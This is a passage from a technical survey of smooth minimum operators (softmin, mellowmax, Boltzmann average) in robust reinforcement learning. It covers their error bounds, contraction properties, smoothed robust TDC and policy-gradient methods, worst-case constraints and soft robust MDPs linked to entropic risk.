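Song, Parr and Carin (2018), in *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator*, show that the error of the Boltzmann average shrinks exponentially as β grows, whereas the known bound for mellowmax shrinks only in proportion to 1/β. For two values that differ by Δ, the Boltzmann error is Δ/(1 + exp(βΔ)), which falls exponentially if Δ stays fixed. For a fixed β, however, the error is largest at Δ ≈ 1.28/β, where it is about 0.28/β. The gaps between values change throughout learning, so a bound that covers every gap can shrink no faster than 1/β. A general bound in the same paper likewise contains a term proportional to 1/(β + 2).

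### Finer and finer state spaces

The summed softmin depends on how many states the designer uses to describe the same environment. If every state is split into two identical copies, the sum of exponentials doubles and the softmin falls by log(2)/β. The averaged softmin does not change if each state's original weight is divided between its two copies.

For a continuous state space, this means that the summed form has no finite limit. Suppose the state x runs from 0 to 1, its value is 10x, and β = 1. Dividing the interval into 100 equal cells gives a summed softmin of about −2.3. With 10,000 cells it is −6.9 and with a million −11.5, although the true minimum remains 0. The averaged softmin with equal weights is about 2.3 in each case, because the average over cells approaches an integral:

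A_β(v) = −(1/β) log ∫ w(x) exp(−βv(x)) dx

The bound log(1/p)/β is no longer useful here, because the weight p of a single cell goes to zero. A better bound uses the combined weight p_ε of all states whose value is within ε of the minimum m. The averaged softmin is then at most m + ε + log(1/p_ε)/β, so the error depends on how much of the state space is almost as bad as the worst state. A narrow region of disastrous states with one millionth of the weight can leave an error of up to 13.8/β, even if the discretisation is perfect.

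### Gradients and how fast they change

Differentiating either logarithmic form gives a set of weights. For the averaged softmin,

∂A_β/∂v_i = q_i, where q_i = w_i exp(−βv_i) / Σ_j w_j exp(−βv_j)

and the summed form has the same derivative without the w. The weights q_i are positive and sum to one. In the example with values 10, 8 and 2, they are 0.22, 0.27 and 0.50 at β = 0.1, and the lowest value takes 99.7 per cent at β = 1. Gao and Pavel warn that the name "softmax" refers to these weights in some papers and to the logarithmic formula in others.

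In the earlier example, state A rose from 1.00 to 1.02, passing state B at 1.01, and the hard minimum moved all its weight from A to B. With a softmin at β = 10, the weight of A falls only from 0.525 to 0.475. At β = 1,000, it falls from above 0.9999 to below 0.0001, so for a step of this size the softmin is no smoother than the hard minimum.

The Lipschitz constant of the softmin's gradient limits how much the weights can change for a given change in the values. If the values move in a direction u, the second derivative of the softmin is −β times the variance of the entries of u under the weights q. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) derives this identity for the smoothed maximum at β = 1. When u has Euclidean length one, its largest and smallest entries differ by at most √2, so their variance is at most (√2)²/4 = ½ and the Lipschitz constant is at most β/2.

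Many papers use the looser Lipschitz constant β, which Gao and Pavel proved. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, shows that β/2 holds in every ℓp norm and cannot be reduced. In the Euclidean norm, softmin approaches this bound when two values tie for lowest and all others are far above them, which is also where the hard minimum switches from one value to the other.

A more accurate softmin is therefore less smooth. To guarantee that the summed softmin is within ε of the minimum, β must be at least log(n)/ε, and at that value the Lipschitz constant can be as large as log(n)/(2ε). For 1,000 states and an error of 0.1, β is about 69 and the constant can reach about 35, and halving the error doubles both.

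### Which softmins preserve the contraction

A large β makes the softmin weights more sensitive to changes in the inputs, but not the softmin value. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) relies on this distinction in its analysis of games with very many players. In that analysis, the log-sum-exp function has a Lipschitz constant of one at every temperature, and the temperature affects only the sensitivity of the policy derived from it.

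The reason is short. Raising any entry of the list never lowers a logarithmic softmin, and adding a constant to all entries adds the same constant to the result. If the lists u and v differ by at most d in every entry, then u is nowhere above v + d, so the softmin of u is at most d above that of v. Exchanging u and v gives the other direction:

| A_β(u) − A_β(v) | ≤ max_i | u_i − v_i |

An operator with this property is a non-expansion, and the summed softmin is one for the same reason. If two value functions differ by at most d, the nominal expectation in the R-contamination backup contributes at most γ(1 − R)d to the difference between their backups, and the softmin contributes at most γRd, for a total of at most γd. The smoothed backup is therefore still a γ-contraction, so the fixed point that Wang and Zou prove exists is also unique.

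The Boltzmann average fails the first of the two conditions. If a value lies more than 1/β above the average, raising it further reduces its weight so much that the average falls. At β = 1, the Boltzmann average of 0 and 2 is 0.238, and that of 0.1 and 1.9 is 0.355. Changing each value by 0.1 therefore changes the average by 0.117. Multiplying by a discount factor of 0.98 only reduces this change to 0.115, which is still more than 0.1.

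Asadi and Littman published the first example in which the Boltzmann average produces more than one fixed point. The example has two states, one of them terminal, two actions and γ = 0.98, and it uses the average as a smooth maximum over the agent's actions. For a range of β there are two fixed points, and at β = 16.55 some backups move the estimates away from both. They also ran SARSA, a temporal-difference method that updates towards the value of the action the agent takes next. With Boltzmann-distributed actions, its estimates kept jumping between the two fixed points. Mellowmax with the same parameter had a single fixed point, and the backups approached it quickly.

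The same can happen with an adversary's minimum. Suppose an agent receives a reward of −0.2 at every step, after which the adversary either keeps it in the same state, with value V, or moves it to a terminal state with value 0. With γ = 0.98, the worst case is to stay for ever, which is worth −0.2/0.02 = −10. The Boltzmann backup with β = 1 is

V ← −0.2 + 0.98 V / (1 + exp(V))

The iteration converges to −0.52 from V = 0 and to −9.98 from V = −5. A third fixed point at −2.99 separates the starting values that lead to each limit. The three fixed points coexist only for β between about 0.66 and 1.50. A designer who starts from zero, as is usual, would conclude that the state is nearly harmless.

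Such failures seem to be uncommon. Among 200 randomly generated decision problems, Asadi and Littman found 8 in which Boltzmann backups had not terminated after 1,000 iterations and 3 in which they had several fixed points. Mellowmax had no failures and needed 201 iterations on average, compared with 232 for Boltzmann.

The defect may also matter little in deep reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues replaced the maximum over actions in the target of a deep Q-network, a neural network trained by Q-learning, and tested it on six Atari games with five random seeds each. Both the Boltzmann average and mellowmax scored higher than the maximum on all six games, and each beat the other on three. They chose the best of three sharpness values for each smooth operator, which somewhat favours both over the maximum. They attribute the gains largely to reduced overestimation. The experiments do not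 show how a Boltzmann minimum behaves in a worst-case backup, because they smooth only the agent's maximum.

### From one backup to the fixed point

A small error in each backup can become a large one in the learned values. Suppose the softmin is never more than ε away from the minimum. Because the backup multiplies the next value by γ, the smoothed backup T_β and the exact backup T differ by at most γε. Let V_β and V* be their fixed points. Then, with |·| for the largest difference at any state,

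|V_β − V*| ≤ |T_β V_β − T V_β| + |T V_β − T V*| ≤ γε + γ |V_β − V*|

and therefore

|V_β − V*| ≤ γε / (1 − γ)

The factor γ/(1 − γ) is 9 at γ = 0.9, 49 at γ = 0.98 and 99 at γ = 0.99. In the R-contamination backup, the softmin is weighted by R, so Wang and Zou obtain the same bound multiplied by R. The fixed point also keeps the direction of the softmin's error, so it is at or below the true worst-case value for the summed softmin and at or above it for the averaged softmin.

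The example with the terminal state shows how much the choice of operator matters. Its true value is −10.

| Operator | Fixed point at β = 1 | Fixed point at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Summed softmin | −10.00 | −10.00 |
| Averaged softmin, equal weights | −0.44 | −6.60 |
| Boltzmann average | −0.52 or −9.98 | −10.00 |

The averaged softmin is a contraction, so its backups converge to a unique fixed point, but this does not guarantee that the fixed point is close to the true value. At β = 1, it is even farther from the true value than the Boltzmann average's incorrect answer. At β = 10, the error is 3.40, which equals the upper bound of 49 × log(2)/10.

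The summed softmin does well here because one value lies far below the other. Suppose instead that all rewards are 0 and the adversary moves the agent between two states forever. Every true value is then 0, and the averaged softmin and the Boltzmann average both give 0. The summed softmin with β = 1 gives −34, so its error again equals the full bound, and all of that error comes from having two states instead of one.

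The derivation relies only on the exact backup being a contraction, so a similar bound holds for the Boltzmann average even if its iterates do not converge. Pan and colleagues show that these iterates eventually stay within log(n)/(β(1 − γ)) of the true values. Their bound lacks the factor γ in the numerator because they apply the smooth maximum to complete action values, outside the discount. They also prove that the error converges to zero if β grows without limit over the sweeps, for instance as the square of the number of sweeps, because discounting shrinks the errors from the early, soft backups toward zero.

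### An adversary who pays for changing the weights

The averaged softmin also has an interpretation as a game. Let an adversary choose a probability distribution q over the values, at a price for departing from the weights w:

A_β(v) = min_q { Σ_i q_i v_i + (1/β) KL(q‖w) }

where KL(q‖w) = Σ_i q_i log(q_i/w_i) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. To see this, let q* be the gradient weights from above. From their definition, v_i = A_β(v) − (1/β) log(q*_i/w_i). Substituting this into the braces turns them into

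A_β(v) + (1/β) KL(q‖q*)

The divergence is zero if q = q* and positive otherwise, so q* is the adversary's best choice and A_β(v) is the resulting value. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula with either a minimum or a maximum. The paper is written in terms of costs, so its pessimistic case is the maximum instead of the minimum used here.

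For the values 10, 8 and 2 at β = 0.1, the adversary raises the weight of the lowest value from 0.33 to 0.50. This lowers the expected value from 6.67 to 5.45, and adding the penalty of 0.62 gives the 6.06 in the first table. A larger β reduces the penalty for departing from w, and in the limit the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest value. If w contains the nominal transition probabilities, the formula is the entropic risk of the next value. The adversary can then put weight only on states that the nominal model can reach, however large β is, as with a Kullback-Leibler uncertainty set.

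The expected value of 5.45 is the Boltzmann average. It leaves out the penalty that the adversary took into account when choosing q, which is why the Boltzmann average is not a non-expansion. If no value changes by more than d, the expression in braces changes by at most d for each fixed q, and so does its minimum over q. The Boltzmann average is not such a minimum, so it can change by more than d.

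The summed softmin has the penalty term (1/β) Σ_i q_i log q_i, which is never positive, so the adversary receives a bonus for spreading its choice over many values. At β = 0.1 the bonus in the example is 10.37, and subtracting it from 5.45 gives the −4.92 in the table. The bonus can be as large as log(n)/β, a limit that rises with the number of states n.

Bhole and colleagues point out that in continuous spaces, the penalty replaces a search for the worst state with an expectation, which an algorithm can estimate from samples. Other penalties also produce smooth operators. *Planning in entropy-regularized Markov decision processes and games* (2026) considers one that, for a minimum, subtracts λ Σ_i √q_i. The weights q_i then fall with the inverse square of the distance from a reference level below all the values, much more slowly than an exponential. The result can be up to λ√n below the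 minimum, where n is the number of states. When n rises from 100 to 10,000, this bound grows tenfold, while log(n) doubles.

### Softening the agent's choice instead

Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning uses the same formulas to soften the agent's maximum over actions, so that the agent chooses good actions more often than bad ones but not exclusively. This does not make the agent robust to a wrong transition model the way the worst-case backup does.

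Suppose action a leads to a state worth 10 or 2, action b leads to one worth 6 or 5, and an adversary chooses which. The exact worst-case values are 2 and 5, so the agent picks b. Replacing the agent's maximum with an averaged smooth maximum, with equal weights and β = 1, lowers the value from 5 to 4.36, and the corresponding softmax policy takes the risky action a about 5 per cent of the time. Softening only the adversary's minimum, with the same weights and β, gives values of 2.69 for a and 5.38 for b. The agent still always picks b but overestimates its guaranteed value. At β = 0.05 the values are 5.60 and 5.49, and the agent switches to a because the softened adversary puts too little weight on a's worse outcome.

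Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, put both kinds of softening into one equation with separate parameters, β_a for actions and β_s for next states:

V(s) = F_{β_a} [ r(s, a) + γ F_{β_s} [ V(s′) ] ]

Here F_β[Z] = (1/β) log E[exp(βZ)]. The outer expectation is over actions from a reference policy, and the inner one is over next states from the nominal model. A positive parameter moves the result towards the maximum and a negative one moves it towards the minimum, so the adversary's sharpness β corresponds to β_s = −β. Ordinary value iteration has β_a = ∞ and β_s = 0. Rosas and colleagues identify β_a = ∞ and β_s = −∞ with the robust Bellman equation, but add that robust reinforcement learning needs a more general notion of uncertainty. At β_s = −∞, the inner term is the minimum over all next states that the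 nominal model can reach. A smaller uncertainty set, such as a total variation ball of radius 0.2, generally gives a different backup.

Bhole and colleagues also keep the two parameters separate, and find a case in which an exponential change of variables makes the Bellman equation linear. This case requires the two parameters to be equal. The agent's parameter is always positive in their formulation, so the transition parameter must be positive too, which means that the agent expects transitions to turn out in its favour. The linear equation is therefore unavailable for an agent that prepares for the worst case.

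## Smoothing the worst next state in temporal-difference and policy-gradient learning

Wang and Zou replace the minimum in the R-contamination backup with a softmin to obtain a gradient method for function approximation, and later papers do the same when they optimise a policy or add constraints. In each case, the softmin provides the smooth gradients that the convergence proof requires.

### The smoothed backup and its error

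For a policy π, the smoothed backup is

(T_β V)(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ(1 − R) Σ_s′ P₀(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ] + γR S_β(V)

where S_β is the summed softmin over all states. Wang and Zou mention that mellowmax, the averaged form, would also work. The fixed point of T_β lies below the exact worst-case value of the policy by at most

γR/(1 − γ) · log|S| / β

With a million states, γ = 0.99 and R = 0.1, the first factor is 9.9 and log|S| is 13.8, so the bound at β = 10 is about 13.7. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values can reach 100, and the error may be almost 14 per cent of the range. To bring the bound down to 1, β has to be about 137.

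As before, the error reaches the bound when all states have the same value. The bound grows logarithmically with the number of states, so with a billion states it would be 20.5 at β = 10.

### Robust TDC step by step

With linear values V_θ(s) = θᵀφ(s), the backup of V_θ is usually not a linear function of the features, so no θ satisfies V_θ = T_β V_θ exactly. Wang and Zou therefore minimise the smoothed projected Bellman error

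J(θ) = ‖ Π T_β V_θ − V_θ ‖²_μ

Here Π replaces the backup with the closest function that the features can represent, and the norm weights each state by μ, the share of time that the training data spend there. For a single transition from s to s′, the temporal-difference error is

δ = r + γ(1 − R) V_θ(s′) + γR S_β(V_θ) − V_θ(s)

Writing φ for φ(s) and C for E[φφᵀ], the objective becomes

J(θ) = E[δφ]ᵀ C⁻¹ E[δφ]

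It is zero when the errors δ have no remaining correlation with any feature. Its gradient follows from differentiating δ:

−½ ∇J(θ) = E[δφ] − γ E[ ( (1 − R) φ(s′) + R Σ_x q_x φ(x) ) φᵀ ] ω, with ω = C⁻¹ E[δφ]

The softmin weights q_x are proportional to exp(−βV_θ(x)). The term E[δφ] is the ordinary temporal-difference update. The rest of the expression corrects this update because changing θ also changes the target.

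The correction multiplies two expectations. If the program estimated both from the same transition, the result would be biased, because the average of a product is not the product of the averages. A single trajectory offers no second, independent transition from the same state. TDC solves this problem with a second weight vector, which keeps a running estimate of ω. After each transition, the program updates both:

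θ ← θ + α_θ [ δφ − γ ( (1 − R) φ(s′) + R Σ_x q_x φ(x) ) φᵀω ]

ω ← ω + α_ω ( δ − φᵀω ) φ

The algorithm works on two time scales, updating ω quickly with the larger step size α_ω and θ slowly. If either vector leaves a ball of radius K, the algorithm moves it back to the nearest point of the ball. When R = 0, the method is ordinary TDC.

The earlier two-state example, with values θ and 2θ, γ = 0.95 and R = 0.2, shows the effect of the correction. For a strongly negative θ, the error δ in state 1 is about 0.14θ, so the uncorrected update makes θ diverge. In robust TDC, once ω matches δ, the update is proportional to 0.14θ − 1.14 × 0.14θ ≈ −0.02θ, which moves θ slowly back towards zero.

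### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Wang and Zou run the algorithm for T steps with step sizes proportional to 1/√T and output θ from a randomly chosen step. The expected squared length of the gradient is then of order log T/√T. Raising T from ten thousand to a million reduces log T/√T by a factor of 6.7. The proof assumes bounded rewards, feature vectors no longer than 1, an invertible matrix C and a Markov chain whose dependence on its starting state decays at a geometric rate.

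A small gradient is weaker evidence of a good solution here than in ordinary TDC, where J is quadratic and any point with zero gradient is a global minimum. The softmin makes J non-convex, so the algorithm may stop at a local minimum or a saddle point.

Even a global minimum of J may not be close to the true worst-case value. In the two-state example, the true value is 0 in both states, and a table would converge to the smoothed fixed point of −2.6/β in both. With these features, the second value must be twice the first, so no θ makes J zero. The minimum is at θ ≈ 1.03/β, so with β = 10 robust TDC assigns the states values of about 0.10 and 0.21. These values are too high, although the summed softmin guarantees an underestimate in a table. A designer therefore cannot rely on the softmin for a safe lower bound once projection is involved.

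The explicit form of the theorem contains constants that grow with β, including the factor (γ + 2γRKβ)². If feature vectors have length at most 1, K must be at least 100 to represent a value of 100. In the example with a million states, raising β from 10 to 137 then multiplies this factor by about 186. Part of this growth is avoidable. The gradient of the softmin is a weighted average of feature vectors, so its length is also at most 1, and γ² could replace this factor. However, the bound also depends on the Lipschitz constant of ∇J, which does increase with β.

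### The Frozen Lake test

Wang and Zou compared robust TDC with ordinary TDC in the 4 × 4 Frozen Lake test mentioned earlier. They trained both on a perturbed lake, where each move ended on a uniformly random square with probability p and followed the true transitions otherwise. The agent chose its actions at random, and each state had five random features. After training each algorithm 30 times, they computed the squared length of ∇J for the unperturbed lake.

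The gradient shrank much faster with robust TDC than with ordinary TDC and varied less between runs. Robust TDC still approached a stationary point under the largest mismatch, where ordinary TDC appeared to diverge. These results are evidence about convergence but do not show how accurate the learned worst-case values were. With 16 states, the exact values would have been easy to compute for comparison.

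The appendix gives the discount factor (0.9), the step sizes (0.1 for θ and 0.5 for ω) and the initial weights, but it does not give the sharpness β or compare different values of it. This omission matters because the bound on the smoothing error depends on β. With 16 states and R = 0.1, the bound is 2.5/β. In the standard version of Frozen Lake, the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, so values lie between 0 and 1. The bound exceeds this whole range at β = 1 and falls to 0.1 at β = 25.

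The unperturbed lake also lies outside the uncertainty set. On the training lake, every square has a probability of at least p/16 of being the next state, so in every model in the R-contamination set around it, that probability is at least (1 − R)p/16. On the unperturbed lake, the probability is zero for most squares because the agent can't reach them in a single move. Even an exact worst-case value for the training lake would therefore guarantee nothing about the unperturbed one.

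### Smoothing the policy gradient

Robust TDC evaluates a given policy. In *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zou (2022) apply the same smoothing to finding a good policy. A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy's parameters in the direction that most increases its expected value when the starting state is drawn from a distribution ρ.

The gradient is easier to understand after separating the minimum from the rest of the value. Let W^π be the ordinary value of π in the nominal model, but with the smaller discount factor γ(1 − R). Substituting into the R-contamination backup confirms that the worst-case value is

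V^π(s) = W^π(s) + γR/(1 − γ) · min_x W^π(x)

The minimum adds the same amount to the value of every state. Its gradient is the gradient of W^π at the worst state and jumps when a different state becomes the worst. For this case, Wang and Zou derive a subgradient, a substitute that exists even where the gradient jumps. They prove that following it leads to the global optimum if the policy is a table of action probabilities, but they do not obtain a rate of convergence.

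With the softmin, the gradient becomes

∇J_β = ∇W^π(ρ) + γR/(1 − γ) Σ_x q_x ∇W^π(x)

where W^π(ρ) is the average of W^π over the starting distribution. All states now contribute, the worst ones most. The gradient is Lipschitz, with a constant proportional to β, and this gives a rate. To come within 3ε of the best worst-case value, Wang and Zou set β = 2γR log|S| / ((1 − γ)ε) and need a number of steps of the order ε⁻³. Ordinary policy gradient needs ε⁻². The additional factor 1/ε arises because a smaller error requires a sharper softmin, and a sharper softmin requires smaller steps.

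The theorem does not guarantee a practical running time for large problems, because the number of steps contains the factor 64|S|/((1 − γ)²ρ_min²), where ρ_min is the lowest starting probability of any state. For a million states and γ = 0.99, this factor alone is at least 6.4 × 10²³.

These results assume exact gradients. The sample-based version first trains a critic to learn the smoothed values, then estimates the policy gradient from simulated trajectories. It needs on the order of ε⁻⁷ samples in total, so halving the error ε takes 128 times as many. The unsmoothed version of this algorithm starts some trajectories in the worst state, which requires a simulator that can be reset to any state.

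### When the minimum affects the policy

The formula for V^π also shows that, in the tabular case, smoothing does not change which policy is best. An ordinary decision problem always has a single policy that maximises W^π in every state. That policy also maximises the lowest value and the softmin, for any β. The best worst-case policy for an R-contamination set is therefore the best ordinary policy for the nominal model with the discount factor γ(1 − R), which is 0.891 in the running example. Ordinary Q-learning with that discount factor finds this policy without computing a minimum. The problem therefore does not require the slower rate of ε⁻³, which comes from the method.

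The minimum does affect the choice of policy if no available policy is best in every state. This can happen when a neural network can represent only some policies, or when the policy must satisfy a constraint.

The experiments in the 2022 paper do not test such a case clearly. Several use randomly generated transitions and give a reward of 1 for one particular action in each state and 0 for all others. A policy that always takes the rewarded action earns the maximum under every transition model, so it is the best policy for both the robust and the ordinary method. Wang and Zou found that the robust method performed much better in the worst case when R was above 0. That advantage must come from a difference in how quickly the two methods learned.

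They also varied the sharpness, β, on a problem with 12 states and 6 actions. Results were poor at β = 1 and approached those of the hard minimum as β increased. The best policy has the same value in all 12 states, and the summed softmin's error is largest when the values are equal, here log 12 ≈ 2.5 at β = 1. If the curves show the smoothed objective, some of the apparent loss at β = 1 is only this offset. The test with neural networks for both policy and critic used the hard minimum, so it provides no evidence about smoothing.

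### Worst-case constraints

Wang, Miao and Zou (2022), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that maximises its worst-case reward value V_r while keeping the worst-case value V_c of a second quantity, the utility, at least at a threshold b. They give the example of a drone that may crash because its battery runs out sooner than in training.

The usual approach combines the two with a multiplier λ ≥ 0:

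min_λ max_θ V_r(θ) + λ ( V_c(θ) − b )

When the policy violates the constraint, λ rises and the utility counts for more. Without uncertainty, the weighted sum is the value of a combined reward. This does not hold in the robust problem, because the worst model for the reward may differ from the worst model for the utility. Raising one minimum can therefore require a different change to the policy than raising the other. Wang and colleagues also show that the standard proof of equivalence between this problem and the constrained one no longer applies.

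Their algorithm alternates between gradient steps in λ and in the policy parameters. The convergence proof requires Lipschitz gradients, which the softmin has but the hard minimum lacks. The algorithm reaches an approximate stationary point, with an error of at most 2ε, in O(ε⁻⁴) steps. If smoothing changes each value function by at most ε, the optimum of the combined problem changes by at most (1 + Λ)ε, where Λ is an upper bound on λ.

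This limit can require a much sharper softmin. Suppose some policy exceeds the threshold by 10 on a scale up to 100, and γ is 0.99. Wang and colleagues' formula for Λ then gives at least 20. With a million states and R = 0.1, keeping the bound on the combined problem at 1 requires a β of about 2,900 instead of 137.

The policy violates the constraint by at most 2ε, provided that λ does not reach its upper limit. In the tabular case, the summed softmin never overstates the worst-case utility, so a policy that satisfies the smoothed constraint also satisfies the exact one. An averaged softmin would not guarantee this. But too soft a minimum can make the constraint impossible to meet. At β = 10, the smoothed utility may be 13.7 too low, which is more than the example's margin of 10.

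The method satisfied the worst-case constraint in tests on random problems, an 8 × 8 Frozen Lake, and a taxi simulation, with contamination levels of 0.2 and 0.3. A non-robust method earned more reward but violated the constraint. A third method, which used the same smoothed critic with an ordinary policy-gradient step, satisfied the constraint but earned less reward than the first. Since the first and third methods both smoothed the minimum, the difference in their rewards is due to the first method's use of the correct gradient.

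### The sum over all states

These methods evaluate the softmin over the whole state space at every update. With a million states and 100 features, this takes about 100 million multiplications per observed transition, compared with a few hundred for ordinary TDC.

For the R-contamination set, the program can avoid most of this work because the formula for V^π separates it into W^π plus a constant. The program can learn W^π by ordinary temporal-difference learning with the discount factor γ(1 − R), then compute the minimum or softmin once, at the end. The same separation holds for linear values if one of the features is constant. The result still depends on how accurate the learned values are in rarely visited states.

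A program could also estimate the softmin from a random sample of states, but this estimate, like the sampled minimum, would usually miss a rare disastrous state. Sampling low-valued states more often would help, but the program would first need a rough estimate of which states those are.

Banerjee and Tsukamoto (2026), in *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning*, keep the hard minimum over all states and try to reduce the number of updates instead. They train a language model to predict the optimal robust action values of a maze from a text description, then start robust Q-learning from this prediction. On mazes of up to 13 × 13 squares, the error fell faster than when learning started from a table of zeros. Preparing the data and training the model took about 20 hours for each maze size. Their discount factor was only 0.7, and the largest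 mazes had R = 0.5 in training. The best policy in those mazes is the same as for an ordinary agent with a discount factor of 0.35. A reward ten steps away then has a weight of only 0.003 per cent, so the results provide little evidence about problems with long horizons.

### Restricting the minimum to neighbouring states

Hwang and Hong (2023), in *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning*, change the uncertainty set itself. They argue that a gust of wind can push a drone to a nearby position but not to an arbitrary one. Their adjacent R-contamination set therefore lets the adversary choose only among the neighbours N(s), the states that the agent can reach from s in one step by some action under the nominal model. In rewards, the backup for an action is

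r(s, a) + γ(1 − R) Σ_s′ P₀(s′ | s, a) V(s′) + γR min_{x ∈ N(s)} V(x)

The robust Bellman operator with the adjacent set is still a γ-contraction. In a grid world with a cliff, the ordinary R-contamination set penalises every square equally for the cliff, however far away it is. With the adjacent set, the direct penalty applies only to squares beside the cliff. Because the minimum then differs from state to state, it can change the best policy even in the tabular case, for example by favouring a route farther from the edge.

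The restriction also shortens the calculation. Hwang and Hong use the hard minimum, but a softmin would benefit too. With at most four neighbours per state, its error bound in the example with a million states and β = 10 would fall from 13.7 to about 1.4. The drawback is that the restricted set excludes any disturbance that no action can produce in the nominal model.

The tabular algorithm ARQ-Learning records which next states it has observed from each state and takes the minimum over that list. Assuming the list already contains the worst next state, the algorithm needs as many samples as ordinary Q-learning, up to a constant factor. However, a rare but dangerous next state may be missing from the list for a long time. The lists also take up too much memory in large state spaces and do not work in continuous ones.

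For those problems, Hwang and Hong add a pessimistic agent, which learns to collect as little reward as possible. At each step both agents act from the same state s. The main agent reaches s′ and the pessimistic one reaches x′, and the learning target becomes

r + γ(1 − R) V(s′) + γR V(x′)

The method no longer requires a search over states, so it can be combined with deep Q-networks and with actor-critic methods for continuous actions. Hwang and Hong report that it achieved higher rewards than standard methods and earlier robust methods when the test environment differed from the training environment.

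The pessimistic agent only approximates the minimum. If transitions are random, it can choose the worst action but not the worst outcome. Suppose the most dangerous action leads to a state worth 0 with probability one third and otherwise to a state worth 9. The minimum over neighbours is 0, but V(x′) averages 6. The target then corresponds to an adversary who replaces the agent's action with probability R. This adversary is weaker than the one in the backup. The pessimistic agent also judges a state by how badly it could itself do from there. It may prefer a narrow ledge from which it can jump, although the main agent would cross the ledge safely and lose more value elsewhere.

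## Penalties on the adversary and their link to entropic risk

The uncertainty sets so far have a hard boundary, so the adversary can use any model inside the set without penalty and no model outside it. A designer who does not know where to put the boundary can instead allow every transition model and penalize each one by its distance from the nominal model. If the penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the worst-case backup is a softmin in the averaged form, with the nominal probabilities as weights. The softmin is then part of the objective and introduces no approximation error.

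### A price instead of a boundary

Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, call this problem a soft robust Markov decision process. Its objective is

max_π min_P̃ E_{π,P̃}[ Σ_t γᵗ ( r(s_t, a_t) + γ D(P̃_t, P₀) ) ]

The adversary picks a model P̃_t at every step, and D measures how far its next-state distribution at (s_t, a_t) lies from the nominal one. The objective adds D to the agent's reward as a penalty on the adversary, so a departure from the nominal model helps the adversary only if it lowers later rewards by more than the penalty. If D is zero inside an uncertainty set and infinite outside it, this becomes the ordinary robust problem.

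With the Kullback-Leibler price, the adversary's problem at one state-action pair is

min_p { Σ_s′ p(s′) V(s′) + (1/β) Σ_s′ p(s′) log( p(s′)/p₀(s′) ) }

By the variational formula for the averaged softmin, the worst model is

p(s′) = p₀(s′) exp(−βV(s′)) / Σ_y p₀(y) exp(−βV(y))

which shifts probability towards low-valued states, and the backup is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) − (γ/β) log E_{s′∼P₀}[ exp(−βV(s′)) ]

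with V(s) = max_a Q(s, a). The minimum over models has become an expectation under the nominal model.

The table shows this backup for the earlier example, in which three next states have values 10, 6 and 1 and nominal probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The reward is 1 and γ is 0.9.

| β | Worst model's probabilities | Divergence | Entropic next value | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0 | 7.90 | 8.110 |
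| 0.1 | 0.46, 0.35, 0.19 | 0.052 | 7.43 | 7.684 |
| 0.5 | 0.05, 0.19, 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.06 | 5.555 |
| 1 | 0.00, 0.02, 0.98 | 2.18 | 3.28 | 3.954 |

At β = 1, the adversary moves the agent to the worst state almost every time, and the expected next value under the adversary's model is 1.11. The entropic value is higher, at 3.28, because it includes the adversary's penalty of 2.18.

### Doubting the model and disliking risk

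An agent can use the same backup without doubting its model, simply because it dislikes risk. Zhang and colleagues prove this equivalence for a large family of penalties. They start from convex risk measures, functions σ that assign a number to an uncertain outcome. Better outcomes never raise the risk, a certain gain of m lowers it by exactly m, and a mixture of two outcomes is at most as risky as the same mixture of their risks. The risk-sensitive value of a policy solves

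V(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) [ r(s, a) − γ σ(P₀(· | s, a), V) ]

By a classical theorem, every convex risk measure is the maximum over distributions p of −E_p[V] − D(p), for some penalty D. Zhang and colleagues show that each policy has the same value in the soft robust problem with this D as in the risk-sensitive problem, and that some deterministic policy is optimal in both. The Kullback-Leibler penalty corresponds to the entropic risk.

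Older work on risk in decision processes mostly uses the Markov risk measure, which also treats the agent's own random choice of action as a source of risk. Its robust counterpart has an uncertainty set that changes with the policy. Zhang and colleagues apply the risk measure to each action separately and then average over actions, so their uncertainty set does not depend on the policy. The two definitions agree for deterministic policies.

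The equivalence concerns risk at each step, which differs from the risk of the total discounted reward. Among the averages that Rosas and colleagues consider, only the exponential family allows a known reward to be taken out of the risk calculation and added separately, but discounting still changes the sharpness. If G is the return from the next state onwards, the entropic risk of r + γG at sharpness β equals r plus γ times the entropic risk of G at sharpness γβ. An agent that applies entropic risk to the total therefore becomes less cautious about later steps. At γ = 0.9, its sharpness after ten steps is 35 per cent of the original. The backup above uses the same β throughout. In the game, the soft robust adversary's penalty is discounted along with the rewards, whereas for the total return only the rewards are discounted.

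### A gradient under the worst model

For a policy with parameters θ, Zhang and colleagues derive the gradient

∇V(s) = E_{π,P̃}[ Σ_t γᵗ Q(s_t, a_t) ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) | s₀ = s ]

This is the ordinary policy gradient, except that the trajectories follow the worst model P̃ for the current policy. Changing θ also changes P̃, but this adds no term to the gradient because P̃ minimises the objective, so small changes in P̃ have no first-order effect.

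When the policy is a table of action probabilities, on the order of ε⁻² gradient steps are enough to come within ε of the best soft robust value, compared with ε⁻³ for Wang and Zou's smoothed method for R-contamination. Zhang and colleagues' ε⁻² bound does not contain β and also covers non-differentiable penalties, including the hard uncertainty set. Smoothness is therefore not necessary for the faster rate when the policy is a table and the worst model is exact. The constants are again too large to predict practical running times. With 100 equally likely starting states, 10 actions and γ = 0.9, the guarantee can require 1.6 × 10¹⁸ steps for an error of 1.

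This assumes that the algorithm can compute the gradient exactly. An agent that interacts with the nominal environment never sees trajectories from P̃. It could reweight its own trajectories, but a few of them would dominate the estimate. In the example with β = 0.5, a transition to the worst state has a weight of 0.76/0.10 = 7.6, so ten such transitions in a row would have a combined weight of more than 600 million. Zhang and colleagues therefore use value learning.

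### Learning the exponential average by regression

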